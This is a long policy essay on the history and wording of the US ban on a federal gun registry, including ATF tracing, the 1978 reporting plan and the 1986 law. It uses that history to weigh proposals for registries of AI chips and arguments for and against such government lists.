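# The US ban on a federal gun registry and its lessons for registries of AI chips

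## Gun sales records, AI chips and what a registry is

A registry is a list of who owns which items, held by or open to a government. The United States has no national registry of ordinary rifles, shotguns and pistols, and a 1986 law forbade federal regulators to set one up. The same law limits the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses and inspects gun dealers, to one routine inspection of each dealer per year. Gun sellers keep the records of their own sales, and ATF consults those records one gun at a time.

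Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence call for governments to list who holds the specialized chips used to train large AI models, and to inspect the data centers that house them, so that officials can find training that a law or treaty forbids. The firearms rules are relevant to these proposals because Congress ruled out a central list for guns, and the country has gone without one for forty years.

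### The dealer's records

Federal licensing of gun businesses dates to 1938, according to Peck and Foster's *Federal Firearms Laws* (2019). Congress replaced that scheme with the broader Gun Control Act of 1968, which requires anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in firearms to have a federal license from ATF. Private owners who occasionally sell their own guns are not in that business and don't need a license. ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) lists 128,960 active licensees for fiscal year 2024, including makers, importers and collectors as well as dealers.

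The record-keeping rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records* subpart, mainly concern two documents. One is Form 4473, the Firearms Transaction Record, which a licensee must complete before selling a gun to anyone without a license. The buyer gives a name, home address, date and place of birth, height, weight, race and citizenship, and certifies that the law does not bar him or her from having a gun and that the gun is not meant for someone whom the law does bar. The licensee checks an identity document, contacts the FBI's background check system and notes the answer, adds the gun's maker, type, model, caliber and serial number, signs, and files the form. The licensee ordinarily does not send a copy to ATF.

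The other document is the dealer's log of guns received and sold, which ATF calls the acquisition and disposition record. When a gun arrives, the dealer enters its description, serial number, date of receipt and supplier on its own line, normally by the close of the next business day. After a sale, the dealer has seven days to add the date and the buyer's name and address. A dealer who numbers the Forms 4473 and files them in order may enter the form's number instead of the buyer's name and address, in which case someone has to pull the form to see who bought the gun. Makers and importers also keep logs. A sale from one licensee to another needs no Form 4473, only entries in both logs.

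Since 2022, dealers have had to keep these records until they go out of business. For most of the time between 1985 and 2022, they could discard the records after 20 years. In May 2026, ATF proposed returning to a fixed period of either 20 or 30 years.

The government does receive some sales information. A dealer that closes with no successor must send its records to ATF within 30 days, and ATF stores them as images. A licensee who sells two or more handguns to one unlicensed buyer within five consecutive business days must report the sale to ATF and to state or local police. A full federal registry also exists for a small class of weapons. Peck and Foster describe how the National Firearms Act of 1934 put machine guns, short-barreled shotguns, silencers and some other devices into a central registry, with a new registration in the new holder's name at every transfer. The Congressional Research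 Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) therefore describes the federal bans as covering "most, but not all, modern firearms".

### One trace, from serial number to first buyer

A trace uses a recovered gun's serial number to follow it from its maker to its first retail buyer. ATF's National Tracing Center in Martinsburg, West Virginia, runs traces, and only for law enforcement agencies with a genuine criminal investigation. The steps below come from ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) and from *Firearms Data* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

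Suppose police find a pistol at the scene of a robbery. They send the center the maker's name, the model, the caliber and the serial number, which federal law requires makers to mark on the gun. Staff check the description, because police often misidentify guns, and compare it with data ATF already holds from earlier traces, theft reports and reports of multiple handgun sales. A match can shorten the search. If nothing matches, an analyst contacts the maker, who looks up the serial number in its log and replies that it shipped the pistol to a wholesaler. The wholesaler looks up the same number and names a shop. The shop finds the sale in its log, pulls the Form 4473 and gives the buyer's name and address to ATF, which passes them to the police. Each licensee has 24 hours to answer.

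The chain of sales often includes a business that has closed. Staff then look through images of its records, which they can locate by license number and gun description but cannot search by buyer's name. ATF's *National Tracing Center* fact sheet describes NTC Connect, a voluntary program that many large makers, importers and wholesalers have joined. The center's analysts search a firm's electronic sales records directly, by serial number only, while the firm keeps custody of the data.

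So the search starts with a gun and leads to a name. An official who wanted to use sellers' logs to find every gun a given person had bought would have to go through the logs of every shop in the country.

The trace stops at the first retail buyer because the duty to keep records falls on licensees. If that buyer sells the pistol to a neighbor, federal law generally does not require either of them to record the sale. ATF says old records become less useful partly because an older gun is more likely to have changed hands privately. If a gun returns to a licensee's stock, however, the licensee logs it again, and a trace may then reach a later buyer, whom ATF calls the last known purchaser. Several states also run licensing or permit systems that serve as registries.

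Two cases show how useful the name of a gun's first buyer can be in an investigation. ATF (2026) recounts that after a gunman fired on an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, a trace of the gun he left behind identified him as its original purchaser, and police arrested him within hours. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in Butler, Pennsylvania, in 2024, a trace of the rifle also led to its original purchaser, but agents identified the shooter from further intelligence that reached them on their way to interview that purchaser. Both examples come from a leaflet in which ATF defends its tracing work, so they were selected as successes.

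### AI chips and why anyone would count them

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run large AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the term only for high-end chips of the kind used in data centers, which excludes the processors in laptops and game consoles. Because chips differ in power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's computing power relative to one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

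Training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. If, for illustration, a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and one chip performs 10¹⁵ a second, the chip working alone would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years. Ten thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would finish in about 116 days. Real chips lose time passing results to one another, so developers use fast networks to join them into a cluster, a group of AI chips that can work on one task. A cluster can in principle span several sites, but distance slows communication, so most sit in a single data center, a building or group of buildings that supplies computers with power, cooling and network connections.

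Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes AI easier to regulate through chips than through its other ingredients. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold, and they come from a handful of suppliers. A government that has set a limit on training can begin by asking who owns enough chips to exceed it. The *Asterisk* magazine article *How We Can Regulate AI* adds the questions of what the owners are doing with the chips and whether the chips are in a country that enforces the rules.

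Ownership is only a rough guide to what the government cares about. The same cluster can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions with an old one the next. A count of large holdings would also miss some dangers, since Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialized models need little computing power but could still do serious harm.

### Four things that go by the name of registry

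People who write about a "chip registry" may have any of four arrangements in mind, and the firearms comparison comes out differently for each.

A maker's own sales ledger is the most modest kind of chip record. Nvidia, like any manufacturer, can record which serial numbers it shipped to whom. This is the counterpart of a gun maker's log, and whether it amounts to a registry depends on what access officials have. A ledger that officials may consult about one chip, for a stated reason, works like the records behind a gun trace. If officials could search it freely, it would serve as a registry even if the company stored it.

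In a central registry, the government, or a body acting for it, holds the list of owners. *OHGOOD*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls some register of who owns AI chips the core of many proposals for regulating computing power, and sketches an organization to run one. Sastry and colleagues include an international chip registry among their options, though they disagree among themselves about which options would be desirable. Convergence Analysis, a research group, evaluated a possible American registry before the 2024 election. It distinguished two duties that a registry might impose, one on makers to register the chips they produce and one on owners to report later transfers. Without the second duty, the registry would go out of date at the first resale, which is also where a gun trace usually ends.

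A list of data centers records each site's address and operator, and perhaps its power supply and the number of chips inside. It is far shorter than a list of chips, and it may omit the chips' owner, because one company can own the building, another can own the chips, and a third can rent the computing time and do the training. The most similar gun record is ATF's list of licensed dealers, which covers businesses and does not record who owns guns.

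The last arrangement is location verification, which checks, usually with timed signals, that a chip is where its owner says it is. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a short policy memo, recommends that the US Department of Commerce adopt chip registration and location verification together. A location check alone shows where a chip is but not who owns it. The federal system for ordinary guns has nothing similar to location verification.

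The word "registry" is disputed for guns too. In *ATF's Illegal Gun Owner Registry*, written for the lobbying group Gun Owners of America, Johnston (2022) calls ATF's holdings a "digital, searchable, centralized registry of guns and gun owners" and points to the tens of millions of out-of-business records that the agency processes in a year. ATF denies that eTrace, the online system police use to request traces, is a registry. The two statements concern different systems, so both could be right. Much of the dispute is about how easily officials must be able to search sales records before those records count as a list of owners.

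Registration is also distinct from inspection. *Compute Governance Literature Review*, another LessWrong post, describes a sequence in which governments first learn where the chips are and who owns them, then use that knowledge to identify the owners able to build dangerous systems and audit them. Either step can exist without the other. ATF officers may enter a dealer's premises and examine the log and the forms, subject to the yearly limit, although no central list of gun buyers exists. A government could also hold a complete list of chip owners but have no right to enter their data centers. It would then know who could carry out prohibited training but could not check whether anyone was doing so.

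### A comparison seldom worked out

People in AI governance have considered guns as a precedent for tracking chips. *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with a large AI policy readership, asks for historical precedents for a system in which owners would declare to regulators, in real time, who possesses which numbered chips. It suggests five to start with: nuclear material and weapons components, firearms, some financial instruments, automobiles and real estate. According to the post, the ideal precedent would involve a physical object of economic importance with both civilian and dangerous uses, and owners would have to register their holdings and every transfer or face penalties. Many of the five lack some of these traits, the post notes. The 1934 act requires registration of machine guns and their transfers, but ordinary American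 guns have no such requirement.

The post does not develop the firearms case further, and few others have. Convergence Analysis called chip registration "widely discussed, but little researched", and used arms-export rules as its American precedents. *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete* (Schlangen, 2026), a student paper, discusses both AI and the 1986 ban, but it is about what AI could extract from gun records. Most conclusions about chips that rest on the history of gun records are therefore inferred by combining two separate bodies of writing.

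Views on government lists of AI chip owners fall into roughly three groups. Some people want the law to ban or tightly limit such lists before they grow into a means of control. Others argue that limits on AI training can't work without a list, and that costly industrial hardware owned by companies is very different from a gun in a private home. A third group would leave the records with makers and sellers, as the firearms system does, and let officials request an entry when they have a reason to.

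## How a 1978 reporting plan led to the 1986 ban on a gun registry

Senator James McClure, the Idaho Republican who sponsored the 1986 law in the Senate, held that the Gun Control Act of 1968 rested on a bargain. The federal government would regulate the gun trade, and in return dealers, rather than any government, would keep the records of who bought guns. His account is consistent with how guns are traced, from one seller's log to the next.

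The text of the 1968 Act fits it less well. Congress declared in the Act that it did not intend "undue or unnecessary" burdens on law-abiding gun owners, but it also gave the Treasury Department, then ATF's parent, a general power to demand reports from licensees. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 1984 *S.914 Report*, on a forerunner of the 1986 law, summarized the licensees' duty as submitting any reports that regulations required. By 1978 ATF was already using this power in small ways. Gun makers filed quarterly production reports, and a separate rule required reports of sales of several handguns to one buyer. The dispute that led to the 1986 law began when ATF tried to use the power on a much larger scale.

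### The proposal of March 1978

On March 21, 1978, ATF proposed four rule changes in a Federal Register notice, *Firearms Regulations* (1978), and invited comments until May 22.

One was a standard serial number. Each maker already had to give its guns unique numbers, but formats varied, and two makers could use the same number. Under the proposal, every new or imported gun would carry 14 characters: three for the maker or importer, two for the year, two for the model and caliber, and seven for the gun's place in that year's run. ATF's example was 3CT78PP0013425, which would mark the 13,425th gun of one model from 1978. ATF expected the change to end confusion in tracing.

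Another change, concerning thefts, would have required licensees to telephone ATF within 24 hours of discovering that a gun had gone missing from stock or in transit, and to mail a written report within seven days. A third would have required makers to add to their quarterly reports a list of the identifying marks on every gun they had produced.

The fourth change, which caused the trouble, would require every licensed maker, importer and dealer to report all its sales and other transfers to ATF within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A licensee with no transfers would have to report that. Reports would include the shipment date and the carrier's name and address for guns sent to other licensees, and the date and a description of the gun for those that went to private buyers. The proposed rule barred licensees from identifying private buyers: "the report shall not contain the name and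 address of the nonlicensee."

ATF said the reports would speed up traces, help the agency decide where to send its staff, reveal unusual flows of guns, and point to dealers who might be diverting guns to illegal buyers.

With the reports on file, ATF could have matched a recovered pistol's serial number to the shop that sold it without first calling the maker and the wholesaler. It would still have had to ask the shop for the Form 4473, because only the shop would know the buyer's name. The government would therefore have held a list of guns and the shops that sold them, but not a registry of owners. Still, the list would have covered every new gun sold by a licensee, and ATF could have learned the buyer's name for any of them with one request to the shop. A later rule could also have added buyers' names to the list.

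Opponents regarded the plan as, in effect, gun registration. In *The Firearms Owners' Protection Act*, a law review history sympathetic to the 1986 law, Hardy (1986) calls the plan an attempt "to achieve firearm registration" through the reporting power. Hardy describes the reports as coming from manufacturers, importers and wholesalers, but ATF's notice also covered retail dealers.

### Congress withholds the money

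Congress responded through ATF's budget. The House cut $4.2 million from the agency's funding for fiscal year 1979. The Senate Appropriations Committee restored $3.8 million of that and added an appropriations rider, a clause that forbids an agency to use its money for a named purpose. The rider barred ATF from spending money to put the new rules into effect.

When the bill reached the floor, the Senate considered an amendment to make the $4.2 million cut after all. In the Congressional Record (1978) for June 27, Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, supported the rider and said he appreciated the interest of sportsmen in his state. But he called the cut "at best premature" and possibly punitive, because ATF also trained state and local police and had major responsibility for antiterrorist investigations. William Hathaway, Maine's other senator, joined him.

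Muskie added a letter from Treasury Secretary Michael Blumenthal, who warned that the cut would eliminate more than 200 permanent positions and almost two-thirds of ATF's technical training. Blumenthal still believed the rules would help fight violent crime, but he said the 1979 budget contained no money for them, so the department would have to return to Congress for funds before it could act. He concluded that the cut had nothing to do with the controversy over the rules. Muskie and Blumenthal defended the agency but did not ask the Senate to defend the plan.

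According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress repeated the rider in every annual spending law from fiscal year 1979 through fiscal year 2012. The 2012 version added the word "hereafter", which made the ban permanent. Until then, it had depended on Congress renewing it each year. The current text forbids ATF to spend money on salaries or administrative expenses for "consolidating or centralizing" licensees' sales records, "or any portion thereof", within the Justice Department, where ATF now sits. This wording would cover any project to bring dealers' records together, not just the quarterly reports of 1978.

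### The enforcement hearings

In Hardy's account, the fight over reporting damaged ATF's credibility, but the larger conflict was over how the agency treated gun owners and dealers. ATF began as the Internal Revenue Service division that enforced alcohol taxes and became a separate bureau in 1972. Around that time the illegal liquor trade collapsed, while almost 40 percent of the agency's staff were still assigned to it. According to Hardy, ATF responded with well-publicized firearms projects, and supervisors gave agents explicit or implicit case quotas.

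The results came out in Senate hearings in 1979 and 1980. Federal law required anyone "engaged in the business" of dealing in guns to have a license but did not define the phrase, and the Treasury conceded that it could not define it either. Some collectors who had sold a few guns faced felony charges for dealing without a license. The Senate Judiciary Committee described cases in which agents alleged a few improper sales and confiscated an owner's whole collection or a dealer's whole stock. In some of these cases, the government kept the guns after a court had acquitted the owner, or for more than two years without bringing charges. One licensee testified that federal agents had told him he did not need to record sales from his personal collection, and that he was later arrested and convicted for failing to record them.

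These accounts come from a committee that approved the bill by 16 votes to 0 and from a historian who favored it, but the executive branch did not dismiss them. A Reagan administration witness called the bill "substantial progress toward rationalizing and modernizing our gun laws", and the administration proposed amendments but did not oppose the bill.

The committee had much less evidence of misuse of records than of improper prosecutions and seizures. It wrote that it had heard no testimony of any specific case in which anyone had misused the records that ATF received from closed dealers. The registry ban guarded against possible future misuse, whereas the complaints about prosecutions and seizures concerned past events.

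Even so, the registry ban was in the bill from the beginning. Members introduced the earliest versions in both houses within months of the first 1979 hearing, and these versions barred any rule that would require the transfer of records to a federal or state facility or establish a system of firearm registration.

### Writing the ban so that tracing survived

The bill took seven years to become law, and much of its content came from negotiations between the Treasury and the National Rifle Association (NRA), the bill's main private supporter. The talks ran through 1981 and resumed in early 1983. The two sides agreed to a limit of one routine inspection a year, among many other things.

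The NRA and the Treasury agreed on the substance of the reporting issue. The NRA wanted a secure bar against any repeat of the 1978 plan or, as Hardy puts it, "anything vaguely resembling that attempt". The Treasury could accept that if it kept three existing rules: one on the records of dealers who had closed, one on multiple handgun sales, and one that let ATF ask a licensee for particular sales information. The NRA opposed these rules on principle but did not want to delay the bill by attacking them.

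This agreement was hard to put into legal language. A broad ban on registration and on transferring records would probably have struck down the three rules. The Treasury's proposal to exempt regulations already in force solved that problem, but the bill also repealed the general power to demand reports, which the rules depended on. The exemption would therefore have protected rules that ATF no longer had the authority to make. The obvious fix was to keep part of the reporting power, but the NRA had argued publicly that the 1968 Act never authorized the three rules, and it could not now accept wording that implied the opposite.

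The negotiators tried several wordings. One said that the repeals would not affect two regulations identified by number. Another relieved licensees of all reporting except what regulations in force before the new law required. McClure objected to that version when it came out of committee. The final bill dropped the exemptions and put the content of the three rules into the statute itself, so nobody had to agree on whether the old rules had been lawful.

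Some gun owners' advocates rejected any compromise that kept the rules. White House papers from early 1984, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *WHORM Subject File Code* folder, include a comparison of the bills by Neal Knox, a former head of the NRA's lobbying arm. Knox called the three rules existing registration regulations and argued that the administration's amendments would give them Congress's approval. He thought the rule on closed dealers already created a central file of gun owners and their guns. Treasury officials replied that without an amendment the bill would prevent the government from keeping any closed dealers' records, which would harm tracing. According to the talking points for a White House meeting with McClure and other senators, the amendments "do nothing to centralize record-keeping".

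McClure and the administration also bargained over who should hold the closed dealers' records and for how long. McClure had proposed giving them to the national archivist for 10 years. The administration preferred to give them to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, for 20 years. In February 1984 McClure accepted the GSA and offered to split the difference on the number of years. The Senate Judiciary Committee's bill that year put the records in the joint custody of the GSA and the Treasury, limited ATF's access mainly to tracing, and required the GSA to dispose of them after 20 years. The committee said joint custody was "intended to reassure law-abiding gun owners" that the records would not become part of a registration system.

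None of those safeguards, which senators had designed to make collecting the records acceptable, reached the statute. The bill that the Senate finally accepted, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Consideration of the House Bill & Passage of S.2414* (1986), requires closed dealers to deliver their records to the Secretary of the Treasury but does not mention the GSA or a date for destroying them. The law that forbade a registry therefore also gave ATF firm legal authority to collect closed dealers' records, including names.

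### From the Senate vote to the signing

The Senate leadership delayed the 1984 bill. Near the end of the session, the bill's sponsors attached a version of it to a spending resolution that Congress had to pass, then withdrew it in return for a promise that the bill would get priority in the next Congress. On July 9, 1985, the Senate passed the new version, S. 49, by 79 votes to 15 after one day of debate.

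Peter Rodino, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, declared the bill "dead on arrival". Its House sponsor, the Missouri Democrat Harold Volkmer, turned to a discharge petition, which can force a bill out of committee and onto the floor if a majority of the whole House, 218 members, signs it. Hardy counts only seven successful petitions in the preceding quarter-century. Volkmer filed his on October 22, 1985, and had 158 signatures in less than two months. The count then stalled for a month, which may have led opponents to assume that the petition had failed. They did not offer a weaker bill of their own until March 1986, when Volkmer already had 203 signatures. The 218th member signed on March 13.

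The House rejected opponents' main package of weakening amendments by 248 votes to 173. Opponents did keep the ban on handgun sales to residents of other states, and a last-minute amendment closed the civilian market to newly made machine guns. The Senate accepted the House version by voice vote on May 6, along with a short companion bill that adjusted three of its provisions. President Reagan signed the Firearms Owners' Protection Act on May 19, 1986.

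Twelve police organizations had campaigned against the bill. In a letter to senators dated April 21, 1986, reprinted in the Congressional Record for May 6, they asked for three amendments, which they described as "bottom-line needs of law enforcement". The first would have let states keep control over guns passing through them. The second would have extended the definition of a dealer to people who supplied terrorists without making a profit. The third would have required dealers to keep recording all their sales. None of the amendments would have changed the registry ban. The police groups wanted dealers to keep complete records so that traces would work, but did not ask in the letter for the power to collect those records.

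### What section 926(a) forbids

The ban is one long sentence in section 926(a) of Title 18 of the United States Code, which authorizes regulations under the Gun Control Act. Its exact wording determines how much it prevents.

The 1986 ban begins "No such rule or regulation", meaning the rules that the Secretary of the Treasury, and now the Attorney General, may issue to carry out the 1968 Act. It therefore restrains the officials who write those rules. Congress could still create a registry by passing an ordinary law, and no statute could take that power away from a later Congress. The ban also does not restrict state legislatures, and some states keep registries of their own.

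The sentence applies to rules "prescribed after the date of the enactment" of the 1986 Act, so earlier regulations survived. The negotiators had cared a great deal about this, but it mattered less once Congress put the three disputed duties into the statute.

The ban protects the records that licensees must keep, "or any portion of the contents of such records". No new rule may require that this material "be recorded at or transferred to" a facility that the United States, a state or a local government owns, manages or controls. The phrase about a portion of the contents looks like a response to the 1978 plan. A quarterly report with the date and description of each gun sold, but no buyer's name, would still send part of the dealer's log to a federal office, so the ban would block it today. The standard serial number would move no records to the government, and this part of the ban does not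 seem to rule it out.

The second half of the sentence forbids any rule that would establish "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions or dispositions". Congress listed guns, owners and sales separately, so a list of guns alone would violate the ban. It did not define "system of registration", and much of the later argument over ATF's databases is about what that phrase covers. Another sentence protects tracing by preserving the government's existing authority to ask, during a criminal investigation, what happened to a particular gun.

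Two changes elsewhere in the Act support the ban. Before 1986, the Secretary could issue rules that he deemed reasonably necessary. Congress limited him to necessary rules and required 90 days' public notice of them. It also rewrote section 923(g), the source of the old reporting power, so that licensees need not submit reports about their records "except as expressly required by this section". Together, these changes removed the authority ATF would need to propose the 1978 reports again.

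The express requirements are the three old rules, which cover multiple handgun sales, the records of dealers that have closed, and requests for particular information. The Secretary makes such a request by letter. The licensee must then submit "all record information required to be kept", or whatever smaller amount the letter specifies, for the periods listed in it.

Read alone, the power to send such letters is very broad. A letter is not a regulation, so the opening words of section 926(a) might not cover letters sent to every dealer. The rider against centralizing records would still be an obstacle to combining the answers. In a 1984 report on an earlier bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the bill's reporting duties gave no authority to use the information for any system of registration. The corresponding part of the 1986 statute has no such sentence, and it also lacks the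 earlier bill's protection against criminal charges based only on a licensee's answers to a letter.

A 2022 rule requires dealers to keep their sales records until they close, and the legal text leaves room for dispute over whether the rule is lawful. The Congressional Research Service reports that some gun rights advocates and members of Congress believe it may violate both the rider and section 926(a). They are concerned that a dealer that can never discard old records will eventually send all of them to ATF. The opposing argument is that the rule only governs what dealers keep on their own premises. The duty to send records in at closing comes from a statute, and section 926(a) limits rules, not statutes.

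### The later bans

Congress extended the ban when the Brady Act of 1993 created a new source of data. The Act required dealers to run background checks on buyers, and the FBI's system for these checks would receive the identity of nearly everyone who tried to buy a gun from a dealer. Section 103(i) reuses much of the 1986 language. It prohibits requiring that records the system generates go to a government facility, or using the system to register guns, owners or sales. The section makes an exception for people whom the law bars from having guns, so the government may keep a list of them.

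The Brady Act clause is stricter than section 926(a) in that it covers what any "department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States" does with the system, as well as the rules they write. An official who built a list of buyers from background checks would violate it even if no regulation required the list.

From fiscal year 2004 Congress also required the FBI to destroy identifying information about approved buyers within 24 hours of telling the dealer the sale could go ahead. The requirement began as an annual spending provision and, like the older rider, became permanent in fiscal year 2012. Other riders restrict the release of ATF's trace data and prevent the agency from electronically retrieving closed dealers' records by a person's name.

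### Which part of the plan caused the reaction

People who opposed the 1978 plan could object to its content, to ATF's legal authority for it, or to ATF itself. The order of events helps distinguish these objections.

The most likely objection to the plan's content was that the list would be complete. Buyers' names cannot have been the immediate objection, since the plan left them out, and both the rider and the 1986 Act protect any portion of dealers' records, with or without names. The rules that did send names to the government, on multiple handgun sales and closed dealers, survived and gained statutory backing. Those rules applied to particular sales and businesses, whereas the 1978 reports would have covered every sale by every licensee. The NRA would accept partial collection that included names but not complete collection that omitted them. Knox, who objected to both, lost that argument.

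The question of legal authority had less influence. ATF based the plan on its general power to issue regulations, and the 1968 Act did provide for reports from licensees. The NRA disputed that the Act went as far as ATF claimed. But Congress repealed the reporting power, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had agreed that the power did not cover the plan. Muskie came closest to objecting on grounds of authority. He was satisfied that ATF could do nothing further without asking Congress for money, and he did not condemn the idea of the reports.

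Distrust of ATF cannot fully explain the reporting plan's defeat in 1978, because the hearings that publicized the agency's conduct began the following year. Some members may already have known of the complaints, since Hardy dates the aggressive enforcement to earlier in the decade. Distrust does much more to explain why a one-year restriction on spending grew into a permanent law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, witnesses at its 1983 hearing pressed above all for a definition of dealing, protection for private collections, limits on inspections and seizures, and proof of criminal intent. A registry ban was not among these main demands. It passed as one sentence in a bill that owed most of its support to complaints about prosecutions, inspections and confiscated guns. On this reading, Congress rejected the plan to collect reports of every sale in 1978 because of objections to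 the plan itself, and complaints about ATF's conduct in cases that had little to do with reporting won the votes to forbid it by statute eight years later.

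## The case for banning or limiting government lists of AI chips

Congress banned a federal gun registry in 1986 without evidence that ATF had misused the sales records it already held. Opponents of registries worried, and still worry, that a later government could misuse a list compiled for good reasons. The same worry could apply to a list of AI chip owners, but few people have made this argument about chips. Gun-rights groups have made it about guns, and supporters of a "right to compute" have made a related argument about computers in general. The strongest case against chip lists combines the two arguments, but this combination is an inference, and no single group has stated it as its position.

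### Why gun-rights groups oppose a list

*Out-of-Business Dealer Records Prompt Concerns of Backdoor Gun Registry* (2021), a post by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, states the core of the argument, that "firearm registries facilitate firearm confiscation." A government has to find guns before it can take them, and finding them is slow as long as each shop keeps its own sales forms. NRA-ILA says this dispersal of records protects owners from abuse.

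The post also describes how a list could grow without anyone deciding to create one. If Congress made private sellers go through licensed dealers, as bills for universal background checks would, dealers would record many more sales. When those dealers closed, their records would go to ATF. If ATF then made its files searchable, it would, in NRA-ILA's view, have a partial registry.

Johnston, writing for Gun Owners of America, goes further, claiming that "history has shown gun registration leads to gun confiscation" and citing a video by his own organization. He also cites a Rasmussen poll in which 51 percent of voters, and 40 percent of Democrats, thought that a federal government with a list of gun owners would probably end up confiscating all guns. The poll is evidence that many people share the fear, which could affect how many would obey a registration law, but it doesn't measure how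 often governments with lists have confiscated guns.

Johnston adds that registration burdens lawful owners and does little to help the police. In a lawsuit over the District of Columbia's registry, a police lieutenant could not recall any case in which registration records had identified who committed a crime, other than illegal possession. Honolulu's police chief told state senators in 2000 that he could not point to a crime solved by registration, though he estimated that his officers spent more than 50,000 hours a year on it. Johnston takes both officials' recollections from secondary sources, but both men worked for departments that ran registries and had reason to defend them. Johnston concludes that registries are mainly useful for "forcing law-abiding citizens to comply with gun control laws".

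Another objection is that a list can do harm even if officials never act on it. Schlangen bases this point on two Supreme Court cases about speech and association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court refused to let the state obtain the NAACP's membership list, because disclosure alone would discourage people from joining. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a rule that made people ask the Post Office to deliver mail classed as communist propaganda. Schlangen argues that a registry could deter gun owners in the same way. He concedes that no court has extended the doctrine to the right to bear arms, and that gun buyers already accept that the government learns something about them through background checks.

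### Cases in which officials had the names

New York City is the closest example of what registry opponents fear. The city began requiring owners of rifles and shotguns to register them in 1967. In 1991 it banned many semiautomatic models as assault weapons, and the police used registration records collected under the earlier law to write to owners, who had to surrender the guns, disable them or take them out of the city.

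The New York case is good evidence that officials will use an old list for a new purpose. It is weaker evidence that the list led to the ban, since legislatures elsewhere have banned similar guns without lists of owners. The police also did not have to collect most of the guns, because owners could keep them outside the city.

A federal action in 1994 complicates the claim that scattered records protect owners. That February, Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen reclassified three shotgun models as destructive devices, a category that the 1934 registration law covers. Until then, shops had sold them like any other shotgun. NRA-ILA quotes ATF's announcement that it would work with manufacturers and dealers to identify the guns' owners and notify each one. Owners then had 30 days to register without paying the usual transfer tax. ATF could seize any unregistered gun, and its owner risked a fine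 of up to $250,000, up to 10 years in prison, or both.

NRA-ILA calls this a forward trace. An ordinary trace starts with one recovered gun, but ATF started with a model and followed the paperwork from the manufacturer to every buyer it could find. ATF could search for lawful owners without a central list, though the search was laborious because the records were scattered among sellers. It could attempt this for three models, but the same search for a popular hunting rifle would involve far more buyers and shops. Owners who registered kept their shotguns, but registration was compulsory and the penalty for refusing was confiscation.

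Canada lost control of the cost of its registry of ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns, and eventually abolished it. Parliament passed a law in 1995 requiring owners to register these guns, and the government expected fees to cover all but about C$2 million of the cost. In 2002 Canada's auditor general reported that the firearms program would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. That figure overstates the cost of the registry because it includes licensing gun owners. Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in 2012 and ordered the records destroyed. Quebec sued to keep its share of the records and lost in the Supreme Court of Canada in 2015.

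Canada's long-gun registry did not lead to the general confiscation that opponents had predicted. In 2020, eight years after abolishing the registry, the government banned about 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms. However, some of those guns belonged to classes that owners still had to register. Canada's experience supports the warnings about cost much better than those about seizure. It also shows that a legislature can destroy a list, which undercuts the idea that registries are permanent.

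### Schlangen's argument that AI could replace a registry

Opponents usually ask whether officials have compiled a list. Schlangen, a law student at the University of Denver, argues that this question is becoming outdated. Officials could use AI to infer who owns guns from records that they hold lawfully for other purposes. He calls the result "registry-equivalent knowledge", meaning the same links between people and guns that a registry would contain, and he divides it into three capabilities:

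- With individual-query capability, an official enters a person's name or other identifying information and receives an estimate of which guns the person owns or has obtained.
- With population-enumeration capability, an official obtains a list of probable gun owners in a geographic area or a demographic group.
- With reverse-trace capability, an official starts from a particular gun, identified by its serial number, make, model or ballistic signature, and obtains its likely owner without going through ATF's manual trace.

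Schlangen considers a system with any one of these capabilities functionally equivalent to a registry. A system with all three would be a "shadow registry", even if no single database had that name.

Schlangen's main example is ATF's collection of records from closed dealers, which stood at nearly 921 million in November 2021, 94 percent of them digitized. Steven Dettelbach, then ATF's director, said in 2024 that the agency pays its software supplier to remove the search function from the scanned images. Schlangen points out that recent AI models don't need that function because they can read a scanned form directly as a picture, including its handwriting. A program could extract the names, addresses and serial numbers, match each person's entries, and build an index.

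He acknowledges that this would take a lot of computing power and produce errors, but the cost may be a smaller obstacle than he suggests. At an illustrative price of one cent per image, reading all 921 million would cost about $9 million. The age of the records is a more serious problem. Even a perfect reading of every form would show only who bought each gun from a dealer. Many of those buyers have since died or sold their guns privately, so officials would have to guess how many still owned them.

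Schlangen does not claim that ATF applies machine learning to its sales records, and says there is no public evidence that it does. He is concerned about the direction of federal policy. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that all government data would eventually go into AI models to provide services to citizens. Kratsios did not mention guns, but Schlangen notes that the policy has no exception for records that a statute restricts.

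Whether current law forbids such a system depends on how courts read "any system of registration" in section 926(a). Schlangen describes three readings. A formal reading covers only databases organized by owner, a functional reading covers any mechanism that lets officials identify owners, and a purposive reading, which he prefers, covers any means of deriving that knowledge. He proposes that courts ask whether a system gives the government any of the three capabilities "reliably and at scale". In *NRA v. Reno* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed the government to keep background check records for six months because, in his summary, they were not comprehensive enough to make up a registry. The closed dealers' records, by contrast, cover decades. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

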